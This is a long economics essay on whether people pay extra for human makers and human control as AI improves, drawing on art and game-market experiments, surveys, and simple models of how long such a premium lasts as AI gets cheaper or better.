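Researchers have studied the effect of such labels most often with art. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis, combines experiments on how people respond to pictures when they know AI was involved. This knowledge had a small negative effect on what people perceived in a picture (16 results from 6 studies) and on their emotions and how they valued it (94 results from 27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on the knowledge and meaning they drew from the picture (49 results from 26 studies). So people may find an AI picture a good deal less meaningful and still like it nearly as much. The results varied considerably with factors such as the style of the art and the age of the audience, and the meta-analysis concludes that the bias is unlikely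 to be structural.

Rating pictures one at a time may understate people's preference for human art. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) compares an experiment in which 250 people used rating scales with one in which 102 people chose between two works. The choices revealed a preference that the ratings did not reliably detect. Columbia Business School describes similar research in which people valued human art more highly only when they had AI art in mind. If the comparison does make people value human art more, competition from AI might help human artists. But choosing between two works when neither has a price doesn't show what anyone would pay for the human one.

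Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a public online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans had made each of 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and named their favourite. People tended to believe that a human had made their favourite, even when AI had. Of those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent picked an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60 percent of those who liked AI art most.

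Chen found the same pattern in an experiment on poems, where people rated each poem before judging who wrote it. Liking a poem may therefore have led them to judge that its author was human. If so, a researcher who found that people pay more for art they *believe* is human-made would learn little about how much they value a human maker. To measure that value, researchers have to assign the authorship labels themselves and charge people for what they choose.

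### A market in computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann did both, in three studies with 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 different computer games. In the first study, 296 people designed three games each. A designer started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote a single message describing an idea, and the same agent carried it out. The model couldn't test the result or try again, so the human designers had an advantage.

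The designers then took the role of customers. They tried a game and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. On average, they would pay $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for human designers' games. These sums are small, but a cinema ticket in the United States costs only about $0.18 per minute.

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and sold their games to 549 new customers. The professionals' games still fetched 0.16 standard deviations less than the AI's. Customers rated the AI's games as more polished, more fun and more creative. The AI's single message averaged 235 words, whereas professionals wrote 89 words per game and amateurs 60, so the AI may have done better partly by offering more ideas.

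These prices could reflect a game's quality, so they don't show whether customers care who designed it. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore didn't tell a random selection of customers who designed the games. If customers prefer human designers, the AI's lead should be smaller among those who knew.

| | AI's lead over human designers |
|---|---|
| Customers who didn't know the designer | 6.8 cents |
| Customers who knew the designer | 6.0 cents |
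| Difference: value of the human label | 0.8 cents |

These figures combine all the customers, and the difference of 0.8 cents could easily be due to chance.

The subtraction would fail if customers without labels could guess who designed each game, but on average they gave the AI's games a 59.3 percent chance of having a human designer and the human games 58.2 percent. It would also fail if customers with labels ignored them, but in the later study they remembered the labels correctly for 92.8 percent of games. Because customers had tried each game before naming a price, the label added little to what they knew about its quality. In Antoniou's terms, they had good evidence, so any value they placed on the label should mostly reflect taste rather than beliefs about human skill.

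The estimate is imprecise, however, because its p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents. The human label could be worth anything from about −5 to 7 cents. The top of that range is nearly a fifth of what customers would pay for a human-designed game, proportionally similar to the premium that people in Zurich put on making a decision themselves. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest preference for human designers. But any such preference wasn't enough to make customers pay more for human-designed games, since those who knew who had designed each game still paid 6 cents more for the AI's.

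In the delegation model, D averaged 6.8 cents for customers who faced the same price for both kinds of game. Some of these customers may have had a θ above that, but the experiment can't show which ones, because each customer saw labels either throughout or not at all.

Customers didn't seem interested in supporting the designers either. In the later study, some of those who saw labels also learned that the human designer would receive whatever amount they stated, and others that their answer wouldn't affect the designer's pay. The two groups' offers didn't detectably differ. Slightly overstating a price costs almost nothing under the spinner method, so customers could have given the designer more at little expense to themselves. Few probably worked that out, but a strong wish to help should have raised their offers anyway.

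Amateur designers had predicted that the AI's games would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals had predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Watching the AI made them slightly less proud of their later games, but it didn't reduce what they would pay to do the work. This weakly supports Gans's suggestion that work means less to people once a machine can do it.

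The result may not fully apply to goods like hand-thrown mugs, because the human designers also used AI, and the labels told customers so. The experiment compared games directed by a person with games directed by an AI, but the same machine wrote the code for both, so a customer who admires skilled human programming would have found little of it in either. Research described by Columbia Business School found that people valued art made by a human and an AI together less than purely human art, but more than art made by AI alone. Customers might therefore have valued the games more if the labels had said they were made without AI.

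The makers were also strangers with no reputation. Conlon and Schwardmann think their findings apply to the sort of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about music and books, where a few stars dominate. A fan who buys a singer's new album wants that particular singer, and may hardly care how the album would score in a blind test. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that customers who got to know a designer might start to care who made the game.

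### The only copy

Buyers can't hang a one-minute browser game on the wall, give it to a friend or keep it from other people. Imas thinks being able to keep a product from others matters a great deal. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group of others couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off.

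Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for physical art prints and varied how much AI had contributed to them. People bid 44 percent more for a human-made print when it was the only copy rather than one of many, but only 21 percent more for an AI-generated print. Imas attributes the difference to AI making a work seem easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

Suppose a buyer values a human-made print and an AI-generated one at $20 each when there are many copies of both. If each were the only copy, the human-made print would be worth $28.80 to her and the AI-generated one $24.20. She would then pay $4.60, or 19 percent, more for the human-made print. It could therefore be true that buyers pay no premium for human-made games but a sizeable one for unique human-made prints.

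This kind of premium favours work that is hard to scale up. A potter can keep selling unique mugs for as long as she makes them, but a recording that reaches a million listeners gains nothing from exclusivity. This helps employment because each sale requires more human work. But AI-generated prints also gained from exclusivity, and sellers may find ways to increase that gain. *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs* reports that people find AI-designed souvenirs less authentic and desirable than human-designed ones, but that verification and limited-time offers make people more willing to buy them.

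People may not pay more even for human-made art when it isn't scarce. Abel and Johnson had 654 Americans read the first half of a short story by GPT-4. Half of them believed an acclaimed author had written it, and the other half knew an AI had. Participants could then give up part of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. They offered about 18 cents on average, and the two groups' averages differed by only 0.2 cents. They had already started the story, so curiosity about the ending may have outweighed any interest in the author.

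Lane, Pickard and Walker reached a similar conclusion in a laboratory experiment with artworks. The title of their 2025 working paper includes the phrase "consumer indifference between human and AI production", and *Valuing AI Art* (2026) cites the paper as the basis for a larger set of auctions. Their experiment is stronger evidence against a general preference for human art than the games are, because people can keep and display a picture.

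### Sales outside the laboratory

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that no existing market offers products that differ only in whether a human helped make them. Sales figures therefore reflect differences in quality, price and novelty as well as a taste for human makers.

Fortune (2026) reported that apps made with AI were less popular than other apps, and gave two possible explanations. The apps may be worse because AI lets inexperienced people build them, or customers may avoid obviously AI-generated apps because they value scarcity and a human contribution. Only the second explanation involves a preference that could persist as AI improves. The figures can't distinguish between the two without a comparison group of customers who don't know which apps were made with AI.

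Online picture sales seem to show the opposite pattern. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes research on a popular image platform where the arrival of AI increased sales but squeezed out human creators. If most buyers wanted something to illustrate a website or a leaflet, we would expect this from the anatomical poster, since people cared less about who designed a picture when they meant to use it than when they meant to display it.

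An AI origin can be a selling point at the top of the art market. A portrait by the robot Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million in November 2024, according to Columbia Business School. But an auction price depends mainly on the two highest bidders, who may have wanted a historical curiosity, so it is very weak evidence of how many people would buy such a picture. The novelty also presumably wears off.

Human providers may have the best prospects in services, because customers often meet them. Starbucks spent years automating its coffee-making, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. According to Imas, its chief executive credited handwritten notes, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay. Better seats don't require baristas, so the reversal can't show how much customers would pay for human service. Imas expects the same preference to protect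 teachers, nurses, therapists and guides, whose attention is part of what people pay for, which seems plausible, though bids for art prints don't test it.

Buyers who pay for human work may not be paying for human decisions, because people sometimes paint by hand a picture that an AI designed. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) is about an auction of art made with AI that Christie's held in early 2025. One of the works, *Golden Breath*, was an image by an AI called Keke that a group of British painters copied onto linen by hand. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* reports that other buyers are commissioning similar work.

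In the game experiment, people supplied the ideas and AI carried them out, and customers paid no detectable premium for the human contribution. A handful of paintings and one experiment can't establish that buyers value human execution more than human judgement. The skull posters suggest the opposite, since people preferred a human designer even though a machine did the printing, but nobody in that experiment had to pay for the poster.

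## The gap between what people say and what they choose

Customers paid no detectable premium for games with a human designer, but human control is very popular in surveys. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, parole, a college place or an earlier medical procedure, and 45 to 54 percent, depending on the decision, didn't want AI involved at all. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reports that 80 percent of Americans were unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. Europeans seem to feel similarly. The Brussels Times'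 *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports an EU survey in which 80 percent wanted careful regulation of AI even if it constrained developers.

Many of the same people use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024, and 27 percent used AI every day. In the EU survey, about 40 percent used generative AI at least weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*.

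### Using AI and letting it decide

Much of this gap isn't a contradiction, because someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter hasn't agreed to let it decide whether she gets parole. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things."

Medicine is a good example. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that Americans are generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks but largely don't want it to work without human oversight. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that more than half would accept AI analysing scans and lab results if a professional supervised it. In the same month, Pew Research Center (2026) found that half of chatbot users had asked a chatbot what was causing their symptoms, and 39 percent had used one for help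 understanding lab results. No professional was supervising the chatbot, but these users still decided for themselves what to do about its answer.

Far fewer people have delegated a decision. In a survey of more than 18,000 people by the consultancy EY (2026), 16 percent had used AI systems that act for them without human intervention. What people say can also match what they report doing. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 62.9 percent of American adults would trust only a human to adjust their medicines. The respondents had recently made limited use of AI for health, and few were willing to pay for an AI nutrition chatbot.

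Hiring may be an exception. Only 34 percent of the Rutgers respondents would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final decision, but when a recruitment firm let job applicants choose their interviewer, 78 percent picked the AI. The applicants knew how they would benefit, including by getting an earlier interview, while most of the survey's respondents presumably weren't looking for a job. The two groups were different people in different situations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

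Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In early 2025, the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that most Europeans supported using robots and AI to make decisions at work. A year later, the industry association Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026) reported that half of Germans rejected AI in their jobs. Few people change their minds that quickly, so the wording probably accounts for some of the difference.

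### Do real choices look different?

Experiments allow a fairer comparison because some record people's opinions about a human and a machine, while others record which one people choose. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 participants. The average Cohen's d was −0.21, with negative values meaning that people favoured the human. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56 times in 100. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to 0.78.

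The results follow a similar pattern to the surveys. People were more averse to AI that acted largely on its own (d = −0.28) than to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05), and more averse to it in law and public safety (−0.45) than in business operations (−0.12). They preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but had no preference between AI and humans without expertise (0.01). The effect was −0.23 when the AI performed as well as the human and −0.11 when it performed better, though the latter could be due to chance.

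Zehnle and colleagues also compared studies by how closely they resembled real life:

| Feature of the study | Average d without it | Average d with it | Results with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took place in the field | −0.21 | −0.25 | 21 |
| Gave participants a real incentive | −0.22 | −0.16 | 52 |
| Measured behaviour | −0.23 | −0.14 | 67 |

The meta-analysis concludes that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic. Its results for incentives and behaviour support that conclusion, but its result for field settings goes in the opposite direction, and none of the three differences is statistically reliable on its own. The estimate for incentives is so imprecise that real stakes could remove the aversion entirely or make it somewhat stronger. I would therefore not rely on this meta-analysis to show that people care less about human control once their choices have real consequences.

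The other large meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, seems to point in the opposite direction. It found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, so people may speak of AI more favourably than they act towards it.

The two findings are compatible if people's opinions of AI are more extreme than their choices. To use made-up numbers, d might be 0.4 in ratings but 0.2 in choices for film recommendations, where people like AI, and −0.4 in ratings but −0.2 in choices for criminal sentences, where they dislike it. A researcher who studied films would find that people act less favourably towards AI than they speak, and one who studied sentences would find the reverse. Qin and colleagues' result concerns appreciation, whereas aversion is more common in Zehnle and colleagues' data.

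The two teams' findings may also not conflict, because the difference of 0.09 between the behavioural results and the others in Zehnle and colleagues' data could be due to chance. The teams may also define behaviour differently. Qin and colleagues classified every outcome as either an attitude or a behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues put 131 results in a category of behavioural responses but counted only 67 as measuring behaviour, so the category presumably includes many statements of intention. Both teams also mostly compared different studies. If researchers tend to measure behaviour in forecasting tasks and attitudes in medical ones, the comparison partly reflects the tasks. A cleaner test would ask people what they would choose and later give the same people that choice.

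### Why answers and choices differ

People don't have to give anything up to state a preference in a survey. Quinnipiac University asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 percent wanted to rely on both, 14 percent on a human alone and 3 percent on AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist there, attributed this to a lack of trust in AI. But anyone who picked both got the AI's accuracy and a radiologist for no extra money, which would appeal even to someone who trusts AI completely. The answers of the 14 percent who chose a human alone are more informative, because those people at least gave up some accuracy, if only hypothetically.

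In the delegation model, a question that mentions no difference in price or quality measures the human share H at a cost D of zero, so it counts everyone with a positive control premium θ, however small. If every applicant at the hypothetical bank would pay up to $1 extra for the loan officer, a survey would find unanimous support for officers, but none of the applicants would use one at the actual cost of $140. A 90 percent majority is therefore compatible with an average preference as small as the one in Zehnle and colleagues' data.

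People may also give the answer they think others approve of. Wanting a human on the parole board sounds responsible, and the Quinnipiac University Poll uses live interviewers, who might make respondents more eager to give that impression. However, a Rutgers online survey found at least as much resistance, so the interviewers are probably not the main cause, though respondents might still want to seem principled to themselves.

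Another possible cause is that respondents have to imagine the AI, since most have never knowingly had software decide whether they get a loan or go to prison. About 90 percent of Zehnle and colleagues' results came from studies that presented the AI only in text, but richer presentations didn't reliably change the preference (d was −0.20 for text and −0.26 for the rest). In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all respondents, so familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to reassure people much. But using a chatbot may not help people imagine software making parole decisions.

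People's choices can be as misleading as their statements, because they often don't notice the AI or can't avoid it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 93 percent of people in the UK had heard of driverless cars, but only 18 percent knew about the use of AI in assessing welfare benefits. Gleeson's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (2026) reports that 53 percent of people in the United States feel they have little or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare. A patient who would pay $100 for a human to read her scan can't show that preference through her choices if the hospital never tells her that software read it.

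Some choices reflect an employer's requirement or a default option. In the Rutgers survey, 44 percent of employed adults used AI for work, and 31 percent said their job required it, so most of those who used it at work may have had little choice. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, some respondents apparently kept whichever decision-maker they started with.

Convenience is different, because a person who gives up human judgement to save time has made a real trade-off. More than half of EY's respondents named faster service and lower costs as the main advantages of AI. If an applicant uses the bank's software because it answers in a minute and the officer takes a week, D should include the wait as well as the officer's fee and mistakes. A researcher who leaves out the wait will underestimate the applicant's θ.

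### What a wrong θ does to the model

Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between hypothetical and real valuations. Suppose the five applicants tell a researcher their premiums are −$30, $20, $60, $150 and $400, but each figure is twice the real one. Their real premiums are then −$15, $10, $30, $75 and $200.

| Cost of keeping control, D | Applicants predicted to choose the officer | Applicants who do |
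|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4 | 4 |
| $40 | 3 | 2 |
| $140 | 2 | 1 |
| $300 | 1 | 0 |

The exaggeration makes no difference at $10, because everyone's true and stated premiums are either both above or both below that cost. At $300, the model would predict no human decisions without it. A survey that predicts today's choices well could therefore still be badly wrong about choices in a future where machines are much better.

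Random errors, such as those from careless answers, can cause a similar problem even if they cancel out on average. Suppose every applicant's true premium is $50, but a third of them state $130, a third state $50 and a third state −$30. The average is still $50. At a D of $100, no applicant wants the officer, but the survey would suggest that a third do. At a D of $30, all of them want the officer, but the survey would suggest that only two thirds do. The errors make the population look more varied than it is, which creates an apparent minority who will pay a great deal for a human.

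Researchers can't correct for this bias by, say, halving every answer, because nobody knows how large it is for decisions like these. Sunstein and Gaffe list the relation between hypothetical situations and real life as one of two open questions about algorithm aversion. Schaap and Bosse's investors seemed to value the final say when the money was imaginary, but showed no detectable preference for it when the money was real. This could mean the hypothetical answers were greatly exaggerated, or just that the £1 at stake was too little for people to care who controlled it.

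### Buying from the machine and voting for the human

Surveys and choices could differ even if both were perfectly accurate, because one loan applicant's choice hardly affects whether society keeps human control, but a law might affect it.

Imagine a town with 1,000 loan applicants, none of whom particularly wants an officer to judge her own application. But they would all like the town to keep enough experienced officers to notice when the software goes wrong and take over if necessary. Suppose that, for this reason, each application an officer judges is worth 50 cents to every applicant. Choosing the officer costs an applicant $140, as before, and brings the town $500 in benefits, of which she receives 50 cents. The table shows her net gain.

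| | Nobody else chooses an officer | All 999 others choose an officer |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses an officer | −$139.50 | $360.00 |
| She chooses the software | $0 | $499.50 |

She is $139.50 better off with the software, whatever the others do. All 1,000 applicants reason this way, so the officers have no work and no one gains anything. If the town required an officer for every application, each applicant would gain $360. Each would therefore vote for the rule but use the software until it took effect.

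More generally, let *n* be the number of applicants and *b* the benefit of each human decision to each of them. An applicant with no other reason to want the officer chooses him only if *b* is at least D, but she gains from the rule whenever *nb* is larger than D. In this town, if *b* is between 14 cents and $140, she will choose the machine for her own application but vote to require officers for everyone. If *b* is 50 cents, she would pay up to $500 to have officers judge all the applications, but only 50 cents extra to have one judge hers. An economist who measured only the second amount might conclude that she doesn't care about human control.

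The example assumes that every human decision adds the same benefit. If 100 applications a year were enough to keep the officers in practice, funding those 100 with a small tax would be much cheaper than the rule. The benefit would also disappear if the officers approved whatever the software recommended, although everyone would still pay for them.

Some people do seem to resemble these applicants. In Bitkom's *KI macht Spaß* (2026), 77 percent of German AI users said they enjoyed using AI, but 32 percent of users would rather live in a world without it. So would 58 percent of non-users and 42 percent of the whole population, which implies that about one German in five uses AI and would also prefer a world without it. These people may be consistent, because giving up their own chatbots would still leave them in a world full of AI. The EU survey gives a similar result. If 80 percent want careful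 regulation and 40 percent use generative AI every week, at least 20 percent of Europeans must do both.

But the people who gave these answers didn't have to give anything up either. Nobody asked the German users what they would pay for a world without AI, and some may just have been complaining. People can also want careful regulation without wanting a human to review decisions. The UK survey was more relevant, since 65 percent of people said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable, but it didn't ask them to pay for the appeals.

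### Does the law reveal what markets miss?

The European Union already has a human-review requirement that applies to lending. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still let software decide alone if the contract makes this necessary or the applicant explicitly consents, but the applicant can then demand human intervention, present her side and contest the decision.

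Article 22 is weak evidence that voters got through politics what they couldn't get as customers. European voters never voted on Article 22 itself, and legislators could have had other reasons for it, such as preventing discrimination or making lenders explain their decisions. Lenders can also spread the cost of the reviews over all their customers, who are unlikely to notice it. We learn little more about θ from people's support for a rule whose cost they don't know than we do from a survey.

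A referendum wouldn't fully solve this problem, because one vote so rarely decides the result. Suppose an applicant in the town doesn't care about human control but likes to think she does. The rule would cost her $140. If her vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being decisive, voting for the rule costs her 14 cents on average, which she can easily afford. When Californians rejected algorithmic risk assessments in 2020, they were also voting on whether to keep cash bail, which makes their preference about algorithms even harder to identify. Better evidence would come from voters who had lived with a rule for years, knew what it added to their bills, and still opposed its repeal.

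How often people use Article 22 wouldn't show how much they value human judgement either. Only applicants the software has refused have reason to ask for a human. They have that reason even if they don't prefer human judgement, because the officer might say yes. In the imaginary town, a right like this would give officers some of the refused applications and leave all the others to the software. It would protect individual applicants against some mistakes but produce much less of the shared benefit that made them vote for officers.

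## How long a limited premium lasts as machines improve

The officer in these examples always costs the applicant $140 more than the software, counting his mistakes. A real bank's software would get cheaper and more accurate, so D would rise, and a premium that keeps an officer in his job this year might not do so in five years. How long it lasts depends heavily on whether the software gets better or only gets cheaper. This is easiest to see with one representative person whose tastes never change.

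### If the machine keeps getting better

The saver earns $1,500 a year by picking her own investments. Suppose software would earn her exactly as much today, costs nothing, and improves at a steady rate *g*. If her own choices are worth *V*, the software's are worth *V*eᵍᵗ after *t* years, and keeping control costs her the difference:

D = *V*(eᵍᵗ − 1)

Suppose also that she will give up at most a proportion *k* of what her own choices earn, so that θ = *kV*. She switches when D reaches θ, which happens when eᵍᵗ = 1 + *k*. Taking logarithms gives the switching date:

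*t\** = ln(1 + *k*) / *g*

Suppose the software improves by 5 percent a year. If *k* is 16.7 percent, the average premium in the Zurich experiment, she switches after 3.1 years, when the software would earn her about $1,750. If *k* is 100 percent, she switches after 13.9 years. The table shows how many years other premiums last.

| Premium, *k* | Machine improves 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
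|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 13.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 900% | 46.1 | 11.5 | 4.6 |

A much larger premium delays the switch only a little longer because the software's growth compounds. Its lead over the saver widens by about $77 in the first year but by about $147 in the fourteenth, so it covers each extra dollar of premium faster than the last. At 5 percent growth, raising *k* from zero to 1 percent delays the switch by about 73 days, while adding one percentage point to a premium of 900 percent delays it by a week. Doubling *g* halves the time that any premium lasts.

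The formula assumes that the saver and the software start out equal. If the software's choices were worth only half as much as hers at first, she would keep control for another 13.9 years, as long as a premium of 100 percent would add. Her switching date alone wouldn't show whether she had valued control or had just been the better investor for a while. Her own choices may also improve, in which case *g* is the difference between the two growth rates. If she learns as fast as the software, even a tiny premium lasts forever.

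### If the machine only gets cheaper

Now suppose a human and a machine do a job equally well and always will. The human charges $100. The machine costs $90, and its price halves every year. Keeping the human then costs

D = 100 − 90 × 2⁻ᵗ

| Year | Machine's price | D | Human's price as a multiple of the machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90.00 | $10.00 | 1.1 |
| 1 | $45.00 | $55.00 | 2.2 |
| 2 | $22.50 | $77.50 | 4.4 |
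| 5 | $2.81 | $97.19 | 36 |
| 10 | $0.09 | $99.91 | 1,138 |

A customer with a premium of $60 switches to the machine after 14 months, and one with a premium of $99 after six and a half years. A customer with a premium of $101 never switches. After ten years the human costs more than a thousand times as much as the machine, but choosing the machine still saves less than $100, because the human's full price is $100.

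A bounded premium can survive a cost advantage that compounds every year, because the customer pays the difference in dollars, which stops growing even as the multiple in the last column compounds. Her premium still has to be large. If the job is worth $600 to her, $101 is about 17 percent of its value, close to the average in Zurich. If it's worth $120, hardly anyone in the experiments would have paid so much.

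If the machine's price fell 13-fold each year instead of by half, the customer with the $60 premium would switch in under four months, but the customer with the $101 premium would still stay with the human.

### What can make the gap grow again

The human's price may rise. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg shows the price of computing hardware falling steeply since 2010 while the cost of employing American workers kept rising. As Poleg warns, a unit of computing and an hour of labour aren't equal amounts of work, so the chart can't show how well machines substitute for people. But once the machine is nearly free, D depends almost entirely on what the human charges. If that rises by 3 percent a year from $100, a customer with a fixed premium of $150 switches to the machine after about 14 years.

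Wages needn't keep rising, however. In the Forethought essay, Trammell expects the simplest models to predict higher wages even after machines can do everything people can, because people would still be relatively better at some tasks than others. But he also thinks wages could fall to zero. Cheaper human work would lower D, though customers who live on their own wages would have less to spend on human work.

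Better quality removes the ceiling more reliably. Suppose the customer with the $150 premium values the job at $500, and the human's price stays at $100. The machine's price halves every year as before, but its work also improves by 5 percent a year. She would never have switched because of price alone, but with the improvement in quality she switches after two and a half years, when the machine saves her $84 and does work worth $66 more.

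But many jobs have a limit to how well anyone can do them. A lender can't make fewer than zero mistakes, so D at the hypothetical bank can't exceed $240 unless officers become more expensive or less accurate, or the software starts to do something else that applicants value. Trammell accepts that people would eventually get very little from more of the goods they already have, but he expects machines to keep inventing new ones. Economists in Mongolia a thousand years ago could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend everything else on songs, but people bought cars and smartphones instead. Similarly, the bank's software might become a service that manages all of an applicant's finances, which no loan officer could match, however accurate.

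Trammell also points out that human work can take up the customer's time. Suppose an evening at a concert is worth $50 to someone, and an evening of machine-made entertainment at home is worth $30, rising by 5 percent a year. After about ten years she would rather stay at home even if the concert were free, so the musicians can't win her back by accepting lower wages.

In contests, the loss from using a human may depend little on the human's fee. Trammell's examples include legal services, marketing and military equipment, where each side's success depends on how much it has compared with the other. Suppose a client is suing for $50,000 and has an even chance of winning if both sides use human lawyers. Her opponent switches to a machine, and her chance falls to 20 percent. If a machine of her own would restore it to 50 percent, staying with her lawyer costs her $15,000 on average, even if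 he works for nothing.

### Firms that have to match their rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a world in which competitors outpace those who refuse to rely on AI for decisions, until replacing human managers seems inevitable. The ceiling on D doesn't protect every firm from this pressure.

If applicants don't care who judges them, a lender has to match the fees of rivals that use software, no matter how much its owner values human judgement. Suppose that, once software is almost free, she loses $70 on each of 1,000 applications a year by keeping people to judge them. That loss of $70,000 a year won't grow, but it will use up savings of $1 million in about 14 years.

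A formal model in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) leaves out any customers who would pay extra for a human. In slightly different notation, an institution's cost is

C = *wR* + *aA* + *L*

where *R* is the amount of human review and *w* its price, *A* is the volume of work that AI handles and *a* its price, and *L* is the cost of delay. Competition forces institutions to minimise C, so as AI gets cheaper and faster they cut human review, beginning with routine tasks and moving on to less routine ones.

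This follows from what the model includes. Suppose clients pay an extra *p* for each hour of human review. The first term becomes (*w* − *p*)*R*, and if *p* is greater than *w*, cutting an hour of review loses more revenue than it saves in wages, even if AI is free. The delay term could still make it worth cutting review. A loan applicant may be happy to wait a week for an officer when software takes a day, but once every other bidder can get a loan within a minute, waiting a week may lose her the house she wants to buy.

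The same paper argues that returning to human review gets more expensive after a switch to machines, because organisations redesign their dashboards around the machine's output, cut staff and let their procedures for exceptions decay. A firm that switched during a brief price war might therefore keep using the machine after its price went back up. The simple model would then put the lasting switch too late, because it treats every choice as reversible.

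### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The 13-fold fall is a real estimate, but of the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks, not the price of judging a loan. In September 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reported research by the group Epoch AI on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), found that electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing had never become cheaper so quickly.

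Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for that level before competitors catch up.

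Running the model is only part of what a customer pays for. Suppose that it accounts for $15 of the machine's $90 price, and the other $75 covers credit records, fraud checks, customer support and someone to take legal responsibility. If only the cost of running the model falls 13-fold a year, the total price drops to about $76 after a year and never goes below $75. D levels off at $25, so a customer with a premium of $30 keeps the human. If the whole $90 had fallen at that rate, she would have switched in about five weeks. The other costs may also fall as AI takes over more of the work, but the benchmark data don't show how quickly.

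Benchmark costs are also calculated for a buyer who wants the same performance every year and always finds the cheapest way to get it. Louis Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) instead builds an index of the prices that companies post for access to their models, adjusted for quality. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the adjusted price per token (a short piece of text) fell by about 40 percent a year. The estimate ranges from 29 to 59 percent under other reasonable ways of handling errors in the quality measure and benchmarks that may have leaked into training data.

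The price of a completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and a newer model may use far more. Zhu tried to estimate this price but couldn't tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so the estimates couldn't capture any change in how many tokens a model used.

The average posted price of the models in the index rose by about 7 percent a year. New models tended to arrive at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, so the quality-adjusted decline came entirely from better models. Buyers were getting more capability for a similar price, which looks more like the saver's steadily improving software than the machine that only gets cheaper, and this weakens the case for relying on the ceiling.

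The improvement was also uneven. Half of the index's total fall came in two months, and the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. A person's premium could easily last through a year of slow progress and then be overtaken in a month when several strong models appear.

More capability may still be worth little to a particular customer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. In programming, a leading model's share of use halved in about nine weeks as newer models replaced it. In role-play this took seven months, and in translation its share didn't decline. Perhaps translation models were already good enough for most of these developers, in which case *g* would be close to zero for them even while benchmark scores kept rising. But the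 developers were choosing between machines, so their choices can't show when a customer would give up a human translator.

### A sum of money, a share of the stakes or a share of income

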